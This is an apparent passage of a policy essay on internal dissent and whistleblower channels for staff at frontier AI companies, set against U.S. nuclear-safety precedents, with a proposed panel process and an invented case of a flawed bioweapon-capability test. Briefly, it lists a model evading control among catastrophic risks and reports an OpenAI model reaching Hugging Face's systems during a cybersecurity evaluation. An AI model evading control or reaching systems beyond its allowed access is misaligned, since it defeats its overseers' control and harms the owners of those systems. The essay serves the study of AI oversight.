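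The subject matter is narrow too. An employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk," or that the company has broken the transparency part of the law. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

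The tester at OpenAI is worried about a model that would help people break into networks. That risk isn't on the list, however large the damage, because a human would be directing the attack. She could still use the process if she believed OpenAI was violating its own published safety framework, since the law requires large developers to comply with theirs. This odd gap means a company could follow the statute exactly and still have no required channel for reporting a serious danger.

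The law also excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that such activity can still be catastrophic.

Even for a concern that qualifies, California's law leaves most of the process to the company. It does not specify who must investigate or require a finding, a final deadline or an appeal. Directors must receive the disclosures but don't have to act on them. If an employee files just after a quarterly report, the board may not hear of her concern for three months, which could easily be after the launch she wanted to stop. The law's civil penalties of up to $1 million cover violations such as missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents, but its list of penalties does not mention the internal process. An employee could go to court, but that would be hard for someone who wanted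 to stay anonymous.

In late November 2025 the European Commission opened a reporting tool inside its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management can all use it. They can attach documents, stay anonymous and use a secure inbox to follow their report and answer questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The tool is for harmful practices and other violations of the Act, so the AI Office may not pursue a concern about something legal. Legal protection for the tool's users began only in August 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* had said it would.

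The EU's general whistleblower directive also has some effect inside companies. In its policy's appendix for EU countries, OpenAI names Compliance as the impartial function that oversees reports. It also promises not to reveal a reporter's identity to anyone except authorized staff without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. The main policy, which covers staff elsewhere, has no such consent rule.

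Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the Senate in May 2025. It was still pending after Grassley tried to speed it through by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill's stated purpose is to prohibit retaliation, which is separate from running a dissent channel.

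Other proposals in Congress could weaken California's rule. A package that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted would put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to Trahan's office (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear whether SB 53's internal process would survive, because it is in the state's labor code, separate from the safety rules for developers.

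### Who uses the channels

None of the five companies appears to have published how many safety concerns it receives, how many it substantiates or how long it takes to handle them. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must report each year on disclosures from covered employees, but only on those the Attorney General has reviewed. The state's report will therefore leave out concerns raised only inside a company, which won't be counted unless the company chooses to count them.

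*Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a campaign post, cites Securities and Exchange Commission data showing that three-quarters of the agency's whistleblower award recipients had first tried to raise the problem inside their organizations. This suggests that people usually try internal channels first, but the data cover only successful securities-law cases, so the pattern may not hold for AI employees.

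AIWI cites research by Kohn and others in which people who had reported internally made up more than nine in ten corporate retaliation cases brought under federal law. It adds that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure can't show this without data on what share of whistleblowers report internally. For example, if 950 whistleblowers reported internally and 50 reported externally, and 90 of the first group and 10 of the second suffered retaliation, the rate would be about 9% (90/950) for internal reporters and 20% (10/50) for external ones. Internal reporting would be safer even though it accounted for 90% of the cases.

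Employees may still avoid dissent channels because they are afraid to use them or do not know about them. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' policies. Because AIWI campaigns for better policies, an independent survey would be more convincing, but DOE's experience with surveys suggests that a good one would be hard to run.

In 2026 several people took their objections outside their companies, or lost their jobs after raising them. In the clearest case of an internal objection, a senior safety executive at OpenAI opposed a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company fired her within weeks, in January. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. It is unclear whether she took her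 concerns to Compliance or only to the people making the decision.

At Google, more than 600 employees signed an open letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified military work. Lau and Frame (2026) report in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the signatories thought the contract's broad wording left few enforceable limits on how the military could use Google's AI. In early May, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google. A hotline would have suited this objection poorly, because hundreds of people shared it and it concerned company strategy. SB 53's process might not have covered it either, because the agreements were for "lawful operational use."

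AI company staff also went public in July with the open letter "Pacing the Frontier." In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV (September 2026) reported that he left before his equity vested. It is unclear whether Coxon or the people behind the July letter had first used their employers' formal channels.

People who resign also lose access to most of the channels. The 2024 letter asked for a process open to former employees, but OpenAI's policy covers only people who currently work for it, except where EU law extends protection. DOE's ECP also excludes former employees.

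### Evaluators and auditors as possible recipients

The 2024 letter asked for concerns to go to company boards, regulators and independent experts. Boards and regulators now get some reports, but independent experts are still mostly left out. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask outside technical experts questions without revealing confidential information. This could help the tester check her reading of the results, but the experts advise her, and the company doesn't have to listen to them.

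On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator might be able to check the tester's results against the model itself, which a regulator receiving a report or an outside adviser cannot easily do.

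It is unclear whether staff will be able to take concerns to these evaluators. An evaluator who depends on the company for access may not want to be known for taking employee complaints. The company may also object that the evaluator's job is to test models, not to settle staff disputes. Both problems seem solvable, but the solutions would have to be in the agreement.

The second, broader promise came on September 29, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The signatories include all the companies whose policies remained unpublished in January. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A board committee could let staff raise concerns above the executives in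 charge of a launch. An auditor could check the answers in a sample of closed concerns, which was never done for DOE's program.

The accord has no legal force, as NDTV Profit (September 2026) pointed out in *'Robust Internal Control'*. The Hanford Joint Council was also based on a voluntary agreement, and it closed within months after the main contractor decided to leave.

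## What a channel for AI-risk dissent would need

AI companies promised auditors and board committees in September 2026, but it is unclear how a worried employee would use them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a dissent channel for a government project to build AGI, AI that matches people at most mental work. The proposed channel is modeled on those at the State Department, the NRC and DOE, and the paper suggests that the NRC's DPO process may be the most instructive. Contractors as well as government staff would need access, it adds. Other researchers and whistleblower groups have proposed further parts of such a channel. The rest of the design below, including every deadline, is inferred from the DOE and NRC record and is untested.

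In an invented case, an evaluator at a frontier developer tests whether a new model could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. The test has 40 questions about laboratory problems, and the company requires extra safeguards for any model that answers at least half of them correctly. The model gets 18 right, or 45%. Two weeks before release, the evaluator notices that the testing software cut off 12 of the other answers halfway and the graders marked all 12 wrong. Two correct answers among those 12 would bring the model to the threshold, and its score with complete answers could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. The head of the launch has heard her concern and thinks the test is good enough.

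### What she could raise

As far as the evaluator knows, nobody has broken a rule. Sayidali and colleagues argue that many of the most serious AI risks involve no rule-breaking, and they want the law to protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger even when nothing illegal has happened. Federal law has used that standard for decades, and they note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. Their proposal is about protection from retaliation, but a company could use the same words to define which concerns its channel accepts.

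DOE's experience also supports giving an AI channel a wide scope. DOE's DPO process excluded fees and schedules unless they related to a technical safety issue, even though they were part of the trouble at Hanford. An AI channel should accept disputes about test results, forecasts of what a model could do, decisions to release it, and the company's own safety policy. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who worried that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. A hotline for rule breaches would not cover these concerns, because they are forecasts.

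The channel should also cover models that only the company's staff can use. In 2026, an OpenAI model reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

A channel open to forecasts could fill up with arguments about the future of AI that no panel could settle, so the submitter should have to name a decision, explain how it could lead to harm, and say what evidence would help settle the matter. The evaluator can do this in a paragraph. The NRC accepts legal and policy disputes as well as technical ones and still gets few filings. But these requirements would turn away someone who thinks the company shouldn't be building such systems at all, and that may be the most important objection anyone there has.

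### Who would judge it

An AI company that let the person in charge of a launch rule on a test that could delay it would repeat the mistake made at Savannah River, where a vice president supervised the investigation of her own program.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes that internal auditors could act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers and take cases to the board of directors. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests a similar role for an ethics board, provided that employees trust it and at least one member has the right expertise. DOE's record suggests going further, since Sandra Black's direct line to her company's president did not protect her. The board of directors should appoint someone outside the product chain to decide these cases, and the chief executive should not be able to dismiss that person.

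Managers could object that they know the model best and will be blamed if it does harm. They would keep most of their responsibility under this design. The decider would rule only on whether the evidence supports the company's claim that the model is below the threshold. If it doesn't, the managers would choose whether to add safeguards, retrain the model or delay it.

A board is not neutral either, because directors of a company preparing to sell shares to the public have a reason to want a launch on time. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI both planned such a sale within a year.

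This is one reason to have a panel. It should have three members: an employee from outside the product team, an expert with no financial tie to the company, and someone the submitter nominates. The NRC's 2004 rules are a better model here than DOE's because they gave the submitter a firmer say over the panel.

The submitter's nominee may well be an ally, but can't decide the case with one vote out of three. The nominee can still point out that the panel is checking the wrong thing, or write a dissent. Secrecy and delay are harder problems, because a company won't show an unreleased model to a stranger at a day's notice. It could keep a roster of perhaps 20 experts who have already signed confidentiality agreements, and let submitters add names in advance. Some of the experts could come from the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed, although those evaluators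 would depend on the company for access.

### Confidential filing

The NRC has a manager relay questions, which shows that a confidential filing can still allow technical discussion. AIWI's *Third Opinion* comes closer to what an AI channel needs. AIWI takes an insider's question through a tool based on Tor, software that hides where a message comes from. AIWI also lets the insider help choose the experts and manages the exchange between them. In a company channel, the outside panel member could manage the exchange, knowing the submitter's name and passing written questions back and forth.

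This would do little for the evaluator, since the head of the launch already knows what she thinks. It could help a colleague who noticed the cut-off answers and has said nothing. But if only four people have seen the raw answers, the launch team can guess who raised the concern.

Random checks would make it harder to guess whether a complaint prompted a review. Suppose a company releases ten models a year and complaints lead to reviews of two. If the channel also reviews four of the other eight, chosen at random, the chance that any given review came from a complaint is only one in three. The panel would have to rerun the whole test each time, because asking for just the 12 cut-off answers would point to someone who had seen them. The random checks would add four reviews a year, though they may find mistakes that nobody reported.

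Employees also need to know whom they may talk to. Two days after the White House accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) says one of them had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). The researchers dispute this and say they acted within the scope of their jobs.

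It is unclear who is right, and Koch campaigns for whistleblowers. Either way, the people still at OpenAI may reasonably wonder what they can safely tell an outside evaluator. Before a dispute arises, a company should state in writing which outsiders staff may share material with and what material they may show them. Whether a dismissal was lawful is a separate question of retaliation law.

### Holding the release

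A review that cannot delay anything may finish too late to matter, which was the risk at Palo Verde. A filing under the Department of Energy's *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues Involving Environmental, Safety, and Health* (2011) did not automatically stop work either.

In an AI channel, the manager who screens a filing should be able to hold a release for up to ten working days. The filing would have to make a specific claim that could change the decision, and the harm would have to be hard to undo. How hard it is to undo depends on the kind of release. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights, the numbers that make up the model, it has published. For a model the company runs itself, launching on time with the extra safeguards switched on may be enough, and it would cost much less than a delay.

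Companies would probably object to this requirement more than to any other, because it lets an employee who is wrong, or just angry, delay a release by two weeks. If four filings a year led to holds and three were groundless, those three would cause six weeks of delay, which could matter a lot in a close race. But the fourth filing matters too, because closing a problem too early can cause a much longer delay later, as it did at Hanford. The company could also limit each release to one hold, so that several employees couldn't delay it one after another.

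Government powers to stop a model would probably be too slow for a dispute like this. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been circulating. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary would have to prove an imminent risk to one court in Washington, and any order to halt training would expire after 45 days. Wiblin harshly criticizes the draft, but even a stronger law of this kind would be poorly suited to a dispute over 12 cut-off answers.

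### Ten working days instead of ninety

DOE allowed 90 working days for a DPO decision, or about 126 calendar days. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable models are. Seventeen models led that index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. At that pace, the leading model would change two or three times in the time DOE allowed for one decision. Even the longest lead, 98 days by OpenAI's o1, was shorter than that.

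The comparison exaggerates the problem a little. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead, even one within the margin of error, and says that several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only clear changes. A model also stays in use after another overtakes it, so a late decision can still do some good. But seven weeks fairly indicates how much a company thinks it loses by waiting. A two-week hold would use up 29% of the median lead.

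DOE set no separate timetable for urgent cases. An AI channel could have one:

1. The manager screens the filing in one working day.
2. The manager appoints a panel from the roster on the next day.
3. The panel has six days to rerun tests, get the launch team's answer and let the submitter respond to it.
4. The decider has two days to rule and give reasons.

That makes ten working days. An appeal could take five more, for a total of three weeks.

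A short review is less accurate. Suppose a model would correctly answer 40% of all questions of this kind, which is safely below the company's 50% threshold. Suppose also that a cautious decider requires safeguards unless the panel can rule out, with 95% confidence, a true rate of 50% or more. With only the existing 40 questions, the decider would impose unnecessary safeguards about two times in three, purely by chance. If a longer review let the panel write and run 400 questions, that would happen about one time in fifty.

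A less cautious rule would reduce these false alarms but let more of the dangerous models through. A six-day panel also has little time to check whether the questions measure the right thing, since a model may answer them well and still be little help to someone working in a lab. So the fast decision should be provisional and settle only the terms of release. The same panel would continue for up to 65 working days, DOE's old limit, and could then tighten or lift the safeguards.

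### Reasons, appeals and published results

A panel reviewing an AI-risk dissent could answer the submitter point by point, as the NRC's panel on the Columbia reactor did, in about two pages. In the evaluator's case, it would state whether the software cut off the answers, what the model scored on a rerun, and whether the company's conclusion still holds.

Without written reasons from the panel, the submitter can't tell whether anyone understood her point, and whoever hears an appeal has nothing to examine. Company lawyers will dislike written reasons, because a document showing that the company overruled a warning could be very expensive if the model later harms someone. They may press panels to write as little as possible, and a legislature could respond by limiting how courts use the reports. But fear of liability could make an executive think harder before overruling a panel.

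DOE's appeals went to an Under Secretary who might already have approved the disputed decision. Two proposals for AI include recipients further from the original decision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that disclosures could go to a company's board or to a designated government body. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how outside evaluators could escalate serious findings, from a senior safety employee to an independent oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to the government. Employees could use the same process.

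The DNFSB influenced Hanford through advice that DOE had to answer in public, and an appeal body for AI could work the same way. It should be able to read the whole file, extend a hold by five working days and publish its advice. The company would then have to accept the advice or explain its refusal.

The United States has no outside body to hear appeals about AI risk, and a company could fairly ask who would staff one and keep the company's secrets. The body could start small, because it would hear only the few cases that are appealed. The bigger difficulty is its legal basis. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that outside escalation may be hard to establish while the assessments are voluntary. An AI company could withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, as the main contractor did at Hanford.

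Publication takes less effort, and the NRC already reports on its process. An AI company should publish yearly counts of filings, rejections at screening, panel reviews, holds, decisions against a panel's advice, and releases that changed, along with the time each step took. It should also publish a short summary of each closed case, delaying any summary whose details would help someone misuse a model.

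When there are only three cases a year, a summary may identify the person who filed. Publishing figures may also make a company that reports ten objections look worse than one whose staff are too scared to object. The outside body could address both problems by collecting figures from every company in the same categories and combining the small figures.

### Asking staff whether they would speak

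DOE's filing counts meant little because nobody knew how many people had kept quiet. AI companies have no better figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies partly on whether they have a "strong speak-up culture." It gave 25% to a framework that points staff to OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, because the framework guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. Checking written policies this way is useful, but it can't show whether employees would actually raise concerns.

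Each year, an outside body should ask a random sample of staff at every company the same questions, such as whether they would report a test that understated a danger and whether they know how. At DOE, this job belongs to an office that has other priorities, the Office of Enterprise Assessments. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported in 2023 that this office would consider a separate assessment of the Employee Concerns Program in fiscal year 2024 or 2025, but it is unclear whether that assessment took place.

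The main weakness of DOE's surveys was that frightened people may not answer. A small sample with persistent follow-up handles this better than an email to everyone. Suppose the body picks 200 employees at random, 160 respond, and 112 of those would report the test. The share of the full sample who would report it is 56% (112/200) if none of the 40 non-respondents would, and 76% (152/200) if all of them would. That range is wide, and sampling error widens it further, but it is narrow enough to show whether a company has a serious problem.

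### The evaluator's two weeks

If the evaluator's employer had copied DOE's 2011 rules, the DPO manager might reject her filing at screening. She would have to show a reasonable probability of significant harm, but even a model well above the threshold might have only a small chance of helping someone make a virus. If the manager rejected the filing, she couldn't appeal.

The table assumes that the manager accepts it and that every step takes the full time allowed.

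| Working day | Under the 2011 rules | Under the proposed design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She files a signed DPO | She files in her own name, since the launch team knows her view |
| 1 | Screening begins | The manager accepts the filing and holds the release |
| 2 | | The manager appoints three panelists, one of them her nominee |
| 8 | | The panel reports on a full rerun of the test |
| 10, the planned release | Screening ends and the model goes out | The decider rules and gives written reasons |
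| 15 | | The outside body advises on any appeal |
| 35 | The manager appoints a panel | The longer review continues |
| 75 | The panel reports | The longer review has finished |
| 90 | She gets a decision, 16 weeks after the release | |

DOE's rules did allow a quicker outcome. If the danger were imminent, the DPO manager would have to alert line management at once, but in this case line management is the launch team, which already disagrees with her. A senior official could stop the release, and the Final Decision Manager could demand an early report. Determined officials might have settled the case within two weeks, but the rules did not require them to try.

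Suppose that, under the proposed design, the model gets 23 of the 40 questions right on the rerun, or 57.5%. The evaluator was right that the test understated the model's ability, and the company has to add its safeguards before launch. If the model instead gets 19 right, or 47.5%, the cut-off answers made little difference and it stays below the threshold. A cautious decider would still want safeguards during the longer review, because 40 questions are too few to distinguish 47.5% from 50%. Her objection would then have shown that the test was always too small for the decision, which is a bigger problem than the one she reported.

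### AI at DOE's own laboratories

DOE is now building AI systems too. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), President Trump ordered the department to create a platform for training scientific models and running AI agents and AI-directed experiments. The department said it would mobilize all 17 national laboratories. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports a first-year total of 297 projects.

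Some of these systems will help run physical equipment. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes a Berkeley Lab project to extend an AI assistant for particle accelerators to more DOE facilities. A Northeastern University team is developing another assistant to help operate a machine that separates rare isotopes.

Trump's order has rules on classification, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the vetting of users. It gives staff who think a system is unsafe no route for raising their concerns, and the annual report it requires need not mention any objections. Staff would have to use DOE's general channels instead. The table shows how far those channels appear to reach, based on the text of the rules governing them, since no decided case is public.

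| Worry | DPO order of 2011 | Employee Concerns Program |
|---|---|---|
| An accelerator assistant could choose settings that expose workers to radiation | Covered, as a technical safety issue | Covered |
| A biology model could help outsiders make a pathogen | Arguable | Covered |
| A model could help people break into computer networks | Probably not, unless it endangers a facility | Covered, as a security concern |
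| Next year's models will be too capable to control | Only if it contradicts a decision, stated position or policy | Probably covered, if it concerns a DOE activity |

The biology model is arguable because DOE asked submitters to describe effects on workers or on "protection of the public or environment from DOE facilities or activities." Releasing a model is a DOE activity, and a pathogen would harm the public. But DOE presumably had leaks and explosions in mind, and a cautious DPO manager could have said so.

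A channel would also need to define who may file, since DOE's order covered only people working for the department, a contractor or a subcontractor. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 70 organizations had joined the mission's consortium, and that industry had committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support. An engineer at an AI company that lends DOE a model may not be working under a DOE contract, even if she knows more about the model's dangers than anyone at the laboratory.

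Since DOE appears to have cancelled the DPO order in August 2026, the second column now mostly describes past practice. The ECP covers most of these concerns but doesn't guarantee a panel, a deadline or an appeal. The simplest fix would be to restore the DPO process, extend it to security and AI misuse, and guarantee access to it in every Genesis partnership agreement.

### Classified disputes

Trump's order compares the Genesis Mission with the Manhattan Project. Some of DOE's AI work will be secret for good reasons, but secrecy reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake, as it did at Hanford. DOE's 2011 order on differing professional opinions had no separate procedure for classified filings.

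The submitter would file on a classified network. Panel members would come from a standing list of people who already hold clearances, including specialists at other laboratories and at least one person whom DOE does not pay. Nobody should be able to suspend the submitter's clearance over the dispute while the panel is reviewing it, since losing the clearance would end her access to the evidence and probably her job.

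Probably few AI experts have security clearances, and most who do presumably work for the government or its contractors. An engineer from another laboratory is therefore a compromise, but much better than a colleague of the person whose decision is disputed. The agency could also pay to clear a few university researchers in advance.

An appeal would need a recipient outside the program who has a security clearance. DOE's Inspector General could take the appeal but would need technical staff to judge it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has experience with technical disputes at weapons sites but, according to its chair, cannot get full reports from DOE. So the recipient would need a legal right to the documents as well as a clearance.

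DOE could still publish the number of cases, how long they took, whether the decider followed the panel, and whether a deployment changed. It could combine several years of data if publishing a single case would reveal a secret program. An agency might use classification to hide an embarrassing result, so the outside recipient should also state publicly whether the summary is fair, though readers would have to take that statement on trust.

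### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

An AI panel will more often than a nuclear one have to judge whether a standard makes sense at all, which is slower and leaves more room for opinion than checking whether the standard was met. When the engineer doubts the fans, a panel can calculate whether they keep hydrogen below the known concentration at which it burns. The evaluator has only her company's threshold, and nobody has shown that a model scoring 50% on her test is dangerous while one scoring 45% is not, so a panel could find that the test was sound but the threshold meaningless. Nuclear standards can be uncertain too, as in the long argument at Hanford over how fast particles settle.

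Harm from AI is also harder to measure. Inspectors can detect a radioactive release and estimate who was exposed. If someone uses a model to help make a virus, investigators may never learn which model it was. If a company holds a model back, nobody will know what would have happened had it been released. So nobody can use outcomes to judge whether the channel's decisions were right. The best substitute may be to repeat the disputed tests a year later with better methods and count how often the panel's findings hold up.

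Of the differences between the Energy Department's contractors and AI companies, competition could do the most damage to a dissent channel. Bechtel had a fee tied to a deadline, but it wasn't racing a rival to finish a waste plant. According to The Irish Times, AI companies fear that Chinese developers would overtake them if they slowed down, and that agreeing with each other to pause could break antitrust law. A company that adopted a strict channel alone might lose ground and then weaken the channel. A law requiring every American developer to have one would remove much of that pressure and probably the antitrust problem, but it wouldn't bind developers abroad.

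On the other hand, AI staff have more power than Hanford's engineers did. A specialist in Hanford's waste probably had few other possible employers. Wiblin argues that AI companies fear losing the people they need if staff decide they work for the bad guys. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, researchers at several companies used group chats and private dinners to discuss how to organize, and some urged their executives to pause development. AI staff could demand a proper channel as a condition of staying. They would do better to ask for one in writing now, because their leverage will shrink if the companies come to need them less.
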